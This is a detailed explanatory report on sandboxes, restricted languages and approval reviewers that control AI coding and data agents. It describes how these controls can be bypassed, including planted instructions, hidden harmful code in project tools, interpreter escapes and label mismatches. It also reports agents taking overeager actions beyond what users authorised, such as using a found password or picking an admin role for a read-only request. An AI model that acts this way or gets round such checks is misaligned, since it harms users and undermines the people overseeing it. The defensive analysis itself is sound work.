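An operator can avoid most of the delay by keeping one container or virtual machine running for the whole task. But a long-lived sandbox accumulates downloaded packages, old scripts and stored credentials that an attacker who gets in later could use. NVIDIA therefore recommends either creating a new sandbox for each task or command, or destroying and rebuilding the sandbox on a regular schedule.

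### How Sandlock divides the work

Some limits are known before a program starts, while others depend on what it does. In Sandlock, the kernel enforces the fixed limits and a supervisor process outside the sandbox enforces the rest. Wang and Zheng's principle is to enforce each rule at the earliest point where software can decide it soundly.

The "closed workspace" profile from the invented policy contains only fixed limits. Sandlock would turn them into Landlock and seccomp rules, which the kernel would enforce without involving the supervisor.

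Suppose the operator now decides to permit request E, which fetches exchange rates from another company's server. Landlock can limit a program to certain ports but not to one named server, so the supervisor has to take part:

1. Before the program starts, Sandlock looks up the server's network address and keeps that address for the whole run.
2. When the program tries to connect, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies the supervisor.
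3. The supervisor copies the requested address and compares it with the permitted one.
4. If they match, the supervisor makes the connection on the program's behalf, using its own copy of the address.

The copy prevents the program from changing the address after the check. Where Sandlock can't rule out such a change, it denies the operation. The supervisor increased the typical round-trip time for a small network message from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a call to a language model takes.

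Some tasks need different limits at different stages. Installing packages requires the network, but running the tests afterwards usually doesn't. Sandlock lets the harness attach a function that is notified when a new program starts and can withdraw network access for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng warn against using this function to block commands by name, because hostile code can rename a tool or include its own version. They instead use the name as a signal to tighten the real restrictions.

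Sandlock can also split a task between several sandboxes. One stage might read private sales records without network access, then pass a summary to another that can use the network but can't open the records. This helps against planted instructions, which are most dangerous when one process has private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Someone still has to divide the task sensibly, and a compromised first stage could put private data in the summary.

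A very short program can use up a computer's memory, so a cap on code length won't reliably stop runaway programs, though that may be part of its purpose. Sandlock limits memory, processor use and the number of processes directly. Wang and Zheng consider these limits adequate for buggy code, but they say the kernel's own resource controls are stronger against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine.

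In ten tests of permitted and forbidden actions, Sandlock behaved as its policy required every time. It also ran the database Redis at almost exactly its normal speed, while Docker ran it at about 76% of that speed. The designers chose the ten cases themselves, so the tests show that the rules take effect but give little evidence of whether they would stop a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng assume that the host kernel is sound, and they recommend microVMs where hostile users share a machine.

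### NVIDIA's controls and Codex's defaults

A sandbox is only as strict as its profile. NVIDIA's January guidance names three controls that it considers mandatory against planted instructions:

- **Block network connections except to approved places.** Otherwise a program can send data out or give an attacker remote access to the machine.
- **Block writes outside the workspace.** Some files elsewhere on a computer run automatically, so changing one can cause code to run later without the sandbox's restrictions.
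- **Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.** These files can define commands that the coding tool runs by itself, often outside the sandbox.

It recommends six more measures. An operator should block reads outside the workspace, run the whole code editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox, and give the sandbox a separate kernel. A person should approve each exception every time it comes up. The sandbox should receive only the passwords and keys that the current task needs, and the operator should clear it out regularly.

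NVIDIA doesn't expect one list of permissions to suit every project. It suggests company-wide denials that no user can override, free access within the workspace except to configuration files, a few specific exceptions, and a person's approval for everything else.

OpenAI made some of these choices differently for Codex. Its *Inside the Codex sandbox*, from November 2026, describes the default profile, ":workspace", as a compromise between caution and useful work. Commands can write in the workspace because the agent would otherwise need permission for every edit. Folders that hold settings for Codex and the version-control system Git stay read-only, so commands can't directly change the sandbox's configuration or add scripts that Git runs automatically.

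Commands can read most files that the user can read, because compilers and other tools depend on files outside the project. OpenAI admits that this may expose sensitive files, including some that contain access keys. Network access is off, so a command can't directly upload what it reads to an outside service. It also can't download packages unless the user grants more access.

| NVIDIA's control | Status | Codex's default |
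|---|---|---|
| Restrict the network | mandatory | network off |
| Block writes outside the workspace | mandatory | blocked, except in temporary folders |
| Protect configuration files | mandatory | Git and Codex settings folders are read-only |
| Block reads outside the workspace | recommended | most reads allowed |
| Put the whole editor in the sandbox | recommended | the sandbox covers commands; the user's editor can run outside it |
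| Separate the kernel | recommended | uses the host's kernel |
| Approve every exception afresh | recommended | a separate approval policy applies |
| Limit access to secrets | recommended | files containing keys may be readable |
| Clear out the sandbox regularly | recommended | commands run in the user's existing environment |

Codex's default therefore comes close to the mandatory controls but departs from several of the recommended ones. A user can tighten it with a sandbox profile like the one in OpenAI's *Permissions* documentation, which blocks files ending in ".env", where developers often keep access keys. Administrators can also list the profiles that users may choose, and Codex then refuses any others, including those that OpenAI adds later. This is an allow-list, like the fourth rule in the invented policy. Internally, OpenAI requires Codex to run in one of two sandbox modes and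 to ask for approval before contacting an unfamiliar site.

OpenAI decided against containers and virtual machines for Codex on a user's own computer because many developers have customised their laptops in ways that are hard to copy. But for developers who deploy their own agents, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises isolated computing such as virtual machines. These positions are consistent if the choice depends on whether the work needs one person's machine. As a compromise, Willison proposes running the agent on the user's computer but sending its commands to a separate Linux sandbox that contains only the folders the user has chosen, so that those commands can't alter the agent's own software.

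Codex on Windows shows why the operating system has to enforce a profile. The first version of its sandbox was designed to work without administrator rights, so it couldn't use the Windows firewall. Instead, it changed settings that common tools check before connecting to the internet. This stopped many tools from connecting, as intended, but a program could ignore the settings, and Wiesen notes that even non-malicious programs sometimes would. The replacement runs commands under a separate Windows account and uses the firewall to block that account's outgoing traffic, but users need administrator rights to set it up.

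### Harm within the limits

A sandbox doesn't prevent code from misusing the access its profile permits, which is why the sixty-character program could overwrite the sales records. OpenAI acknowledges that Codex has this limitation. An agent could, for example, alter a development tool stored in the project folder, and the user's editor might later run that tool outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on the model's training to reduce this risk, so safety again depends partly on a model's judgement, which Willison wanted to avoid.

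Network permissions raise the same problem. If the program in request E is allowed to contact a server, the sandbox can't distinguish between fetching exchange rates from that server and sending sales figures to it. GitLab points out that every service on an allow-list also adds to what the code can reach, because an agent that takes over the service can use its connections too.

NVIDIA's testers attacked company agents over six months. Where strict network controls were in force, the testers had to work entirely through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. But they could still persuade some agents to reveal passwords and keys in the chat, which the network controls didn't cover. NVIDIA gives no success rates, so the size of the benefit is unclear. In July it advised keeping long-lived credentials out of the agent's reach. Willison's sandbox does this with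 a proxy, a program that relays network requests and adds the access key to each one after it leaves the sandbox.

In July, NVIDIA also called for a strict list of permitted commands wherever an agent needs a command line. In January, it had expected operating-system restrictions to make such lists largely redundant. Its July position, which combines fixed rules with a sandbox, is closer to Brooker's.

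Defenders of the sandbox can accept all this and still reply that it limits the damage, provided it is running and has no exploitable flaw. The limit is the same for a one-line Bash command as for 11,400 characters of Python. An operator who trusts the sandbox could therefore avoid wrongly blocking requests B and C.

The operator can also narrow the profile to suit the task. The sales agent needs to read the records and save charts, so the operator could make the records read-only and have the charts saved in a separate folder. The sixty-character program would then fail. If a task has to change the records, Sandlock can hold the changes until the harness accepts or discards them. Neither measure would catch a program that draws a chart with the wrong totals, because that program would use only files that the task requires.

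## The case for allowing only languages with limited powers

An ordinary Python program can request any file or network connection from the operating system, and a sandbox must block the requests its profile doesn't allow. Some designers would prefer a language in which programs can't make those requests at all. A program in such a language can still do arithmetic, run loops and handle text, but to affect anything outside itself it has to call functions the operator supplies, and each function checks the policy before acting.

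A rule about languages is much stronger under this arrangement. The invented sales policy allows both Python and SQL, but only SQL comes with its own permission check, in the database engine, so a rule that only checks for the label "Python" gives little protection. Several recent designs try to give general-purpose scripts their own permission check too.

Curiosity's *The sandbox model*, the documentation for Computerwelt, states the principle well: "the boundary is made of absences rather than rules". Computerwelt runs shell scripts, but every command is a function inside the product, and none can start another program. A script that names a command Computerwelt doesn't implement gets a "not found" error. Computerwelt's default file system is empty and held in memory. Curiosity would treat a built-in command that called a real shell as a bug, because it would immediately give the script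 the host's powers.

NVIDIA objects that harness checks miss whatever a permitted program starts next. This objection is much weaker if the language doesn't let programs start other programs.

### Rex: a script, a policy and a checked call

In May 2026, AWS released Trusted Remote Execution (Rex), open-source software for maintenance work on live servers, such as reading logs and restarting services. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* explains that a script normally has all the permissions of the account that runs it, so a script meant to read a log file could also delete one. Code review and lists of approved commands offer little help if an agent has only just written the script.

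Rex handles each script as follows:

1. The agent writes the script in Rhai, a small language that developers embed in other programs. Rhai has no functions of its own for reaching files, networks or processes.
2. When the script needs something from the machine, it calls an operation in Rex's toolkit, such as "read" or "write".
3. Rex checks the operation and its target against a Cedar policy, which the owner of the service wrote separately from the script.
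4. If the policy permits the operation, Rex makes the system call and returns the result.
5. If the policy doesn't permit it, Rex makes no system call and returns an access-denied error.

In AWS's example, the policy permits a script to open and read files. The script tries to write a greeting to a temporary file and read it back. It fails at the first line, and the error message includes the refused action, "create", and the file. Once the operator adds "create" and "write" to the policy, the same script finishes. An agent that receives such an error can work out what went wrong and try something else, which is harder with the bare error code a kernel usually returns.

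Rex also avoids a weakness in the invented policy, which relied on the model or the harness to label the language correctly. Rex needs no label because its engine can run only Rhai, so a Bash script sent to it won't run. The other facts in the check, the action and the file, are equally reliable because Rex takes them from the call itself and not from a description of the program.

How limited the language is still depends on the toolkit and the policy. According to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch*, the toolkit covers files, folders, network tools, processes, system services and disk statistics. If a policy permitted all of this on every target, a Rhai script would be nearly as dangerous as a Bash script.

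Another program might also replace a file with a link to a different file after Rex checks the path but before Rex opens it. Where possible, Rex therefore uses a file descriptor, the handle that the operating system issues for a file that is already open. According to Help Net Security, this reduces the risk but does not remove it.

The policy has to be somewhere the agent can't edit it. Trusted Remote Execution's *Remote Execution via SSM* describes keeping the policy on the server and having the caller send only a script. The operator prepares several entry points, each with its own Cedar policy, and AWS's identity service determines which ones a caller may use. An agent that investigates faults could have an entry point for reading logs and listing processes, without a general login to the server.

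For servers outside AWS, the Trusted Remote Execution project suggests that the operator sign the script and the policy together. Software on the server verifies the signature before running anything. This suits scripts that a person prepares in advance. An agent that writes its own scripts shouldn't hold the signing key, because it could then also sign its own policy.

### Strands Box: interpreters that consult the policy

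Rex requires the agent to write in a language that few people use, while Strands Box, which AWS released in October 2026, lets the agent keep using shell commands and Python. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes the tool as a developer preview that runs only on Macs with Apple's own chips, with Linux support planned.

Strands Box puts the agent inside Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, and sends its actions through four checkpoints: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a network gateway, and a broker for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Brooker, who wrote AWS's companion post on the design, says the sandbox guarantees that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box."

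Suppose a Python program in Strands Box tries to open a file of customer data. The interpreter first consults a policy engine, which denies any action it checks unless a rule permits it. The rules are written in Dogwood, a language AWS released in August 2026 that lets a rule depend on the agent's past actions. If the engine allows the read, it also records it. When a shell command later tries to contact an outside website, the network gateway consults the same engine, which can deny the connection because of the earlier read, even though Python, not the shell, read the file.

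A container or virtual machine limits which files and servers the code can reach, but it doesn't normally limit the order in which the code uses them. Strands Box adds rules about that order and still lets the agent use familiar languages.

Its coverage depends on how the operator sets it up. The configuration file can grant the agent direct access to chosen files. Seatbelt still enforces the limits on those files, but reads and writes to them bypass the policy engine and don't appear in its history. If the operator granted direct access to the folder of customer data, the rule about outside websites would never take effect. To apply a rule to a file, the operator has to leave that file off the direct-access list, so that the agent can reach it only through the interpreters.

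Strands Shell, a related AWS tool, shows how small such an environment can be. Strands Agents describes it as a shell with its own versions of common commands such as "grep", "find" and "curl", none of which starts a separate program. The agent can reach only the files, internal addresses and credentials the operator has declared. Its GitHub description lists 25 built-in functions, 33 commands and the small scripting language Lua.

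Policies for these tools can be difficult to write. Brooker admits that Dogwood rules can look hard to read, and suggests having coding agents write them. AWS later released a preview of Greenlight, a service in which a language model drafts the rules from a company's procedures and past tool calls. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that the service looks for conflicting rules, much as Cedar Analysis does, and shows which recorded calls a change would block. Once a team approves the rules, Greenlight can install them in Strands Box.

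### DrugClaw's restricted Python

A designer can also start with Python and remove most of it. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, DrugClaw, that uses this approach to search for answers to questions about medicines. DrugClaw draws on 57 data sources, each with its own search options. A single fixed interface would lose many of those options, but letting the model run arbitrary Python would be unsafe, so the model writes a short program for each search in a restricted form of Python.

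An invented program might find the typical strength of a drug's effect on a protein, given several laboratory measurements:

```
import statistics
records = skill.retrieve(drug="imatinib", target="ABL1")
values = [r["ic50"] for r in records]
print(statistics.median(values))
```

DrugClaw applies five restrictions to a program like this:

1. **Syntax.** Software parses the program into a tree in which each loop, definition or other element is a node. It rejects the program if the tree contains any of nine types of node. These cover "while" loops, "with" blocks, class definitions, small unnamed functions, declarations that reach variables elsewhere in the program, and several asynchronous features.
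2. **Imports.** The program may import only four modules, which handle the JSON data format, mathematics, text patterns and statistics.
3. **Built-in functions.** It may use 24 listed names, such as "len", "sum" and "print". The list leaves out functions that open files or run text as code.
4. **Access to the data source.** The program receives a proxy for the data source, here called "skill", and the proxy blocks access to Python's internal attributes.
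5. **Time.** A timer stops the program if it runs too long.

The invented program passes the first three checks and would probably finish well within the time limit. The timer is still necessary even though the syntax check bans "while" loops, because DrugClaw permits "for" loops and the "range" function, and a loop over a large enough range can run for a very long time.

If any of these restrictions stops a program, DrugClaw calls the data source's standard search function with the original question. The search may be less precise, but the user still gets an answer. DrugClaw logs the failure without telling the user. In the runs that Wang and colleagues report, the checks rejected fewer than 1% of programs and the timer stopped fewer than 0.5% of calls.

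These low rates suggest that a model can work well in a very small language when the task is equally small. But they come from ordinary questions about drugs, so they measure inconvenience and don't show whether the restrictions would stop an attacker. The fallback also depends on the task. DrugClaw has a standard search for every data source, but the sales agent has no standard function to fall back on if a policy rejects the program it uses to merge twelve tables.

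### What the agent gives up

DrugClaw's rules would prevent the sales agent from completing even request A, the chart of monthly sales, because its program couldn't import a charting library or open the sales file. The operator could supply one function that reads the records and another that draws a chart. Each added function would make the language more useful, but the operator would also have to secure it.

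Libraries are harder to accommodate than single functions. A Python program that merges tables would often use pandas, a popular data-analysis library. Pandas can read and write files by itself, and much of it is compiled code that a check on Python syntax can't examine. An operator who allows the whole library therefore gives up much of the protection. If the operator bans it, the model has to write the merging code itself, which makes the program longer and probably adds mistakes. The difficulty is likely to be greater in Rhai, because models are trained on far less Rhai than Python.

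Coding agents need even more, because they run compilers, package installers and test suites, which are ordinary programs that make their own system calls. A language that can't start programs can't run any of these. If the operator adds a function that starts them, the interpreter's checks don't cover what those programs do, so the operating-system sandbox has to contain them.

Limited languages suit narrow, repeated jobs, such as reading logs, restarting a known service or searching a database. These jobs need only a few operations, which an operator can list in advance. An agent that has to build whatever software it finds in a repository needs something closer to the full capabilities of a computer.

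### More code to trust

Every checkpoint in these designs is itself a program, and a mistake in it can let code bypass the policy. Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough to test completely, and an interpreter for a language as large as Python is far too big for that.

Brooker makes this objection to AWS's own product. Strands Box has a larger trusted computing base (the code that must work correctly for the protection to hold) than the alternatives. It includes interpreters and software that intercepts network protocols, both of which are complex. AWS wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it in several ways, including with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Brooker still accepts that "more code means more opportunity for bugs" and that a bug could let an agent bypass the policy. The admission deserves some weight because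 Brooker has reason to favour the design. InfoQ (2026) credits Dogwood's release to Brooker, an AWS vice-president, and two others.

Developers can verify some of the trusted code more thoroughly. AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023) describes how AWS built a mathematical model of Cedar's decision engine, proved properties of the model, and tested that the working software matched it. Rex benefits from that work, but the proofs cover Cedar's decisions and not the requests that the toolkit sends to it. If a toolkit function reported one file to Cedar and opened another, Cedar could decide correctly and the script would still get a file that the policy forbids.

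Python and JavaScript have a poor record as sandboxes in their own right. Developers have repeatedly removed the dangerous functions from a full interpreter and run hostile code in what was left. Other people then found ways to reach the removed functions, and the maintainers of several such projects eventually gave up or told users not to rely on them for security.

The main reason is that both languages let a program inspect and change its own objects as it runs, and those objects are linked to others throughout the process. Wang and colleagues added the proxy because an attacker could try to follow such links from the data source back into the program that runs DrugClaw. A designer who starts with the whole language has to find every such link, and a new version of the language may add more.

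DrugClaw's lists of allowed imports and built-in functions at least block anything new by default. Its syntax check, however, bans nine types of node and allows the rest. If a later version of Python added a new kind of statement, DrugClaw would allow it without anyone having decided to.

Rhai's designers never gave it access to the machine, so Rex has no such access to remove. This history is therefore weaker evidence against Rex than against DrugClaw. Rex still isn't immune, because Rhai's interpreter and Rex's toolkit can contain mistakes, and attackers have probably examined them much less than the main JavaScript engines.

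Newer JavaScript designs also isolate the agent's code rather than only removing functions. Rivet's *Security Model* describes agentOS, which gives the code a separate file system, process list and set of network connections. The code can reach the real machine only through interfaces that apply a policy. The product is still in beta, and Rivet says its security review isn't finished.

### A second boundary outside the language

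The usual answer to the trusted-code objection is to put the interpreter inside another sandbox. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* calls Strands Shell "a mediation layer, not a hardened sandbox", because it runs in the same process as the developer's own software. If an attacker might control the code, Strands Agents advises running the shell in a container. The shell then applies detailed rules within a container boundary that the kernel enforces.

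Akamai sells a similar combination. Its product runs the agent in WebAssembly, a program format in which code can reach only its own memory and the functions the host supplies. Inside that sandbox, the agent's own JavaScript or Python runs in a second environment from which Akamai has removed risky functions.

| System | What the agent writes | Checks in the language or its runtime | Further limit |
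|---|---|---|---|
| Rex | Rhai | Cedar policy on each toolkit call | whatever the operator adds |
| Strands Box | shell and Python | both interpreters consult the policy engine | macOS Seatbelt |
| Strands Shell | shell and Lua | only declared files, addresses and credentials | a container, advised for hostile code |
| DrugClaw | restricted Python | syntax, imports, built-in functions and a proxy | a time limit |
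| Akamai Agent Sandbox | JavaScript or Python | risky functions removed | WebAssembly |

How much the outer sandbox helps depends on where the bug is. If a program escapes from the Python interpreter and starts making system calls directly, the operating system still applies the outer limits, so the program can't open files or connections that those limits forbid. In Strands Box, the program would also get only placeholders for the access keys that the operator has configured, because the network gateway inserts the real keys, much as Willison's proxy does.

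But the outer sandbox must allow everything the interpreter might legitimately need during the task, and a program that escapes the interpreter can use all of that access in any order. For example, if a container lets Strands Shell read customer files and contact an outside server, an escaped program could send the files to that server, even if the shell's own rules would have prevented it.

The outer sandbox gives no protection against a bug in a component that has permission to act outside it. A gateway that misread a web address might forward a forbidden request, and Seatbelt would not stop it because the gateway is allowed to forward requests. The operator can limit the damage by giving each such component as few permissions as possible. For instance, a Rex installation that only reads logs could run under an account that cannot change them.

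## The case for reviewing each program

The sixty-character program that overwrites the sales records satisfies all four rules in the invented policy. A limited language would also permit it if the operator had supplied a function that writes to those records. The program does what it should if the user asked the agent to replace the old figures, but it destroys data if the user asked for a chart. Its language, length, rate and sandbox are the same in both cases, so some designers want a person or a second model to compare each program with the task before it runs.

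Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give an example from software development. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". "make clean" runs whatever the project's Makefile lists under "clean". In one project it deletes a folder of build files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. A rule that always allows or always blocks the command will be wrong for one of these projects.

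Many of the rules developers write for their agents depend on this kind of context. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules in CLAUDE.md files with the controls built into Claude Code. An automated classifier estimated that the built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, and a check by human annotators suggested that the true share is far lower. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, and permission patterns don't inspect file contents.

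### How Codex and Claude Code combine rules with review

For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026. They found that in both Codex and Claude Code, fixed rules now settle the clear cases, a model reviews the rest, and a person or the operating system provides a backstop. Three months earlier, they had described Codex as having no model reviewer. Their account of Claude Code is less certain because they worked from a circulating copy of its source code, not an official release.

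Codex's rules cover commands that the agent wants to run outside the sandbox. A rule for the sales agent could look like this, with an invented script:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["python3", "fetch_rates.py"],
    decision = "prompt",
    justification = "Contacts the exchange-rate server",
    match = ["python3 fetch_rates.py --currency EUR"],
    not_match = ["python3 merge_tables.py"],
)
```

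The pattern lists the words a command must begin with. The decision can be "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden". The last two fields contain examples that test the pattern. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex checks these examples when it loads the file, which can reveal a mistake in the pattern before the rule takes effect. If several rules match, the strictest decision applies. Codex also splits a simple chain of commands and checks each part, so permission for one command doesn't extend to the next. When applying the rules, Codex treats a script that uses loops or variables as one command.

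The rule above identifies a script by its name. If somebody changes fetch_rates.py to also send out sales figures, the rule still matches and produces the same decision. Whoever answers the prompt has to notice the change.

By default, Codex asks the user for approval. If the user turns on Auto-review, the request goes to a second model instead. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action proposed. It can also do read-only lookups, though it rarely does. If the reviewer times out or returns an unreadable answer, the command doesn't run. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews.

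Claude Code calls its equivalent "auto mode". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes fixed rules that allow read-only tools and edits inside the project folder. A classifier, a model used only to allow or block actions, reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if no user is present. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan as of November.

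Codex would run the sixty-character program without review, because the program stays inside the sandbox and Auto-review covers only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. In Claude Code, the agent would normally run it through a shell command, which the classifier would review. Claude Code is therefore closer to reviewing each program, while Codex relies on the sandbox for most of them.

### Approval fatigue

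Users know more than anyone else about the purpose of their task, which is a reason to have them review each program. But users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. To test how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were in a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

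Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may refuse more often when their own files are at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. Still, these two factors would need to have a very large effect to explain the gap between testers and auto mode.

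Fatigue also leads people to switch the prompts off. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules let any Python or JavaScript program run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rules in OpenAI's internal use of Codex, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command that begins with "python".

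Some approval prompts are too unclear for even an attentive user to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the consequences clear (some reports fall into both groups). Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in products show only the raw command on a single line.

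People object more often when they review something larger. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. They may reject a plan because it is poorly designed rather than dangerous, so the difference doesn't measure how much better they are at finding harm in plans, though it does suggest that they read them. However, approving a plan doesn't determine how the agent will carry it out. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to have found another compromise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that they turn on automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupt the agent more often.

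### Whether approval can override a rule

Because a tired user may approve almost anything, it matters whether rules can override an approval. Waxell requests approval first and then applies its rules, so it can block a command that a person has approved. People may therefore spend time reviewing requests that the rules would have blocked anyway, which adds to their fatigue. Codex avoids this by blocking commands marked "forbidden" without requesting approval.

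A user may also disagree with a model reviewer. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too. It considers the user's approval but can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. In Claude Code, the classifier is never supposed to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Claude Code applies its permission rules before the classifier, but auto mode sets aside any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Otherwise, a rule that allowed all Python would let the riskiest commands run without review.

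### How often model reviewers err

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions the first has flagged. The first stage alone would block 8.5% of ordinary tool calls, which would interrupt the agent often. Adding the second stage cuts this to 0.4%, but it also lets through more real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised, for instance by using a password it happened to find. The share of these that get through rises from 6.6% to 17%.

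The two companies have published these figures for their complete reviewers:

| Product | Data | Harmful actions passed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | – | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| Claude Code | dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | – |
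| Codex | real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved | – | 0.9% |
| Codex | synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | – |
| Codex | synthetic attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% | – |

The rates for the two products aren't comparable, because each company used its own cases. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those actions came from real sessions, but there were only 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.7% covers attacks that try to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues add deletions and tampering, the share that gets through rises to 9.8%, though they consider most of the extra misses too minor to block. The 0.9% of harmless requests blocked rests on the assumption that every request a user approved was harmless. People approve requests readily, so the reviewer may have been right to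 block some of these.

After a wrongful denial, the agent usually has to do little more than try again. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work.

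### Whether the reviewer repeats the agent's mistakes

The main objection to a model reviewer is that it may go wrong for the same reasons as the agent. Both are language models, sometimes from the same company, and text that misleads one might mislead the other. The risk is clearest when a single model does both jobs. Barbaste and colleagues describe an example in the coding agent OpenHands, which has an option for the agent to rate the danger of its own actions.

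Using a separate reviewer removes one source of error. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the main agent is trained to finish the task and may therefore treat an approval as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer's only job is to judge the action. Anthropic also withholds information from its classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. When Anthropic tried including the withheld material, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results, which give it more context but also expose it to planted text.

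A test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much a second model helps. The testers made 720 attempts to plant instructions for each agent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex without restrictions, 19% succeeded, compared with 5.8% when Auto-review was on. The rate would hardly have fallen if the reviewer had shared all of the agent's mistakes, although the sandbox that comes with Auto-review may explain part of the drop. OpenAI has since released a new version. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without the classifier, so this result is weak evidence of how much the classifier helps.

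The objection is stronger for overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The agent and the classifier both interpreted the request too broadly. Anthropic hasn't found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

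A fixed rule can't check whether the user consented to an action. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. A classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. A fixed rule could ban that role, but it would also block administrators who needed it.

Reviewers still can't judge what they aren't shown. Wu and colleagues hid harmful code inside project tools that a user had asked the agent to run, then tested six existing systems, most of which judge only the text of the request and command. Harm occurred in 35% to 94% of the tasks, depending on the system. Their own system, Caper, gives the reviewer evidence of what the command does:

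1. It saves a copy of the agent's container and switches off the network.
2. It runs the command and records the files it reads or changes and the connections it attempts.
3. It sends a short report of these effects to a model, along with the user's task.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the results. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

In one example, a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies also read a file of access keys and tried to contact outside servers. The command's name suggested neither action, but both appeared in the report, and the reviewer blocked it. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with hidden code. Caper blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. Wu and colleagues built this benchmark themselves and ran each task once. They tested Claude Code's auto mode with an OpenAI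 model as the classifier, so the result doesn't measure Anthropic's own classifier.

Caper can undo only what happens inside the container. It couldn't recall an email or restore a deleted record on another company's server, so it keeps the network off during the trial run. Its reviewer therefore needs a working sandbox. OpenAI also treats review as an addition to the sandbox, and advises operators who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox's limits before teaching the reviewer to approve more. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review offers no guarantee, since their own testers misled it, and that it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

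## What a program's language and length reveal about its danger

A reviewer tries to work out what a program will do to the user's data. Two of the four rules in the invented sales policy are much cruder, checking only that the program is in Python or SQL and that it has at most 8,000 characters. Such rules could catch programs that are more dangerous than average, or they could make other controls work better. There is little evidence that they catch dangerous programs, but a better case that they help other controls, and the Linux kernel provides a precedent.

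### The label, the text and the interpreters

A language rule can apply to the request's label, the text of the code, or the interpreters the code can start. Request A in the sales example is labeled "Python" and contains Python code. But if the sandbox also contains Bash, the program can start it, and a rule that checks only the label will not prevent this.

In Waxell's product, the developer's software reports the language, code and file paths of a planned run, then runs the command in a separate step. In the documentation's sample, the command appears once in the report and again in the line that runs it, and nothing in the sample ensures that the two match. If a developer changed only one, the policy would check a different command from the one the computer runs.

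The label must also match the policy's list exactly. For commands on the user's own machine, the list should contain "shell", which won't match a request labeled "bash" or "sh". On a list of allowed languages, this mismatch wrongly blocks the request. If Waxell matches its list of blocked languages in the same way, a mismatch there would let the code through.

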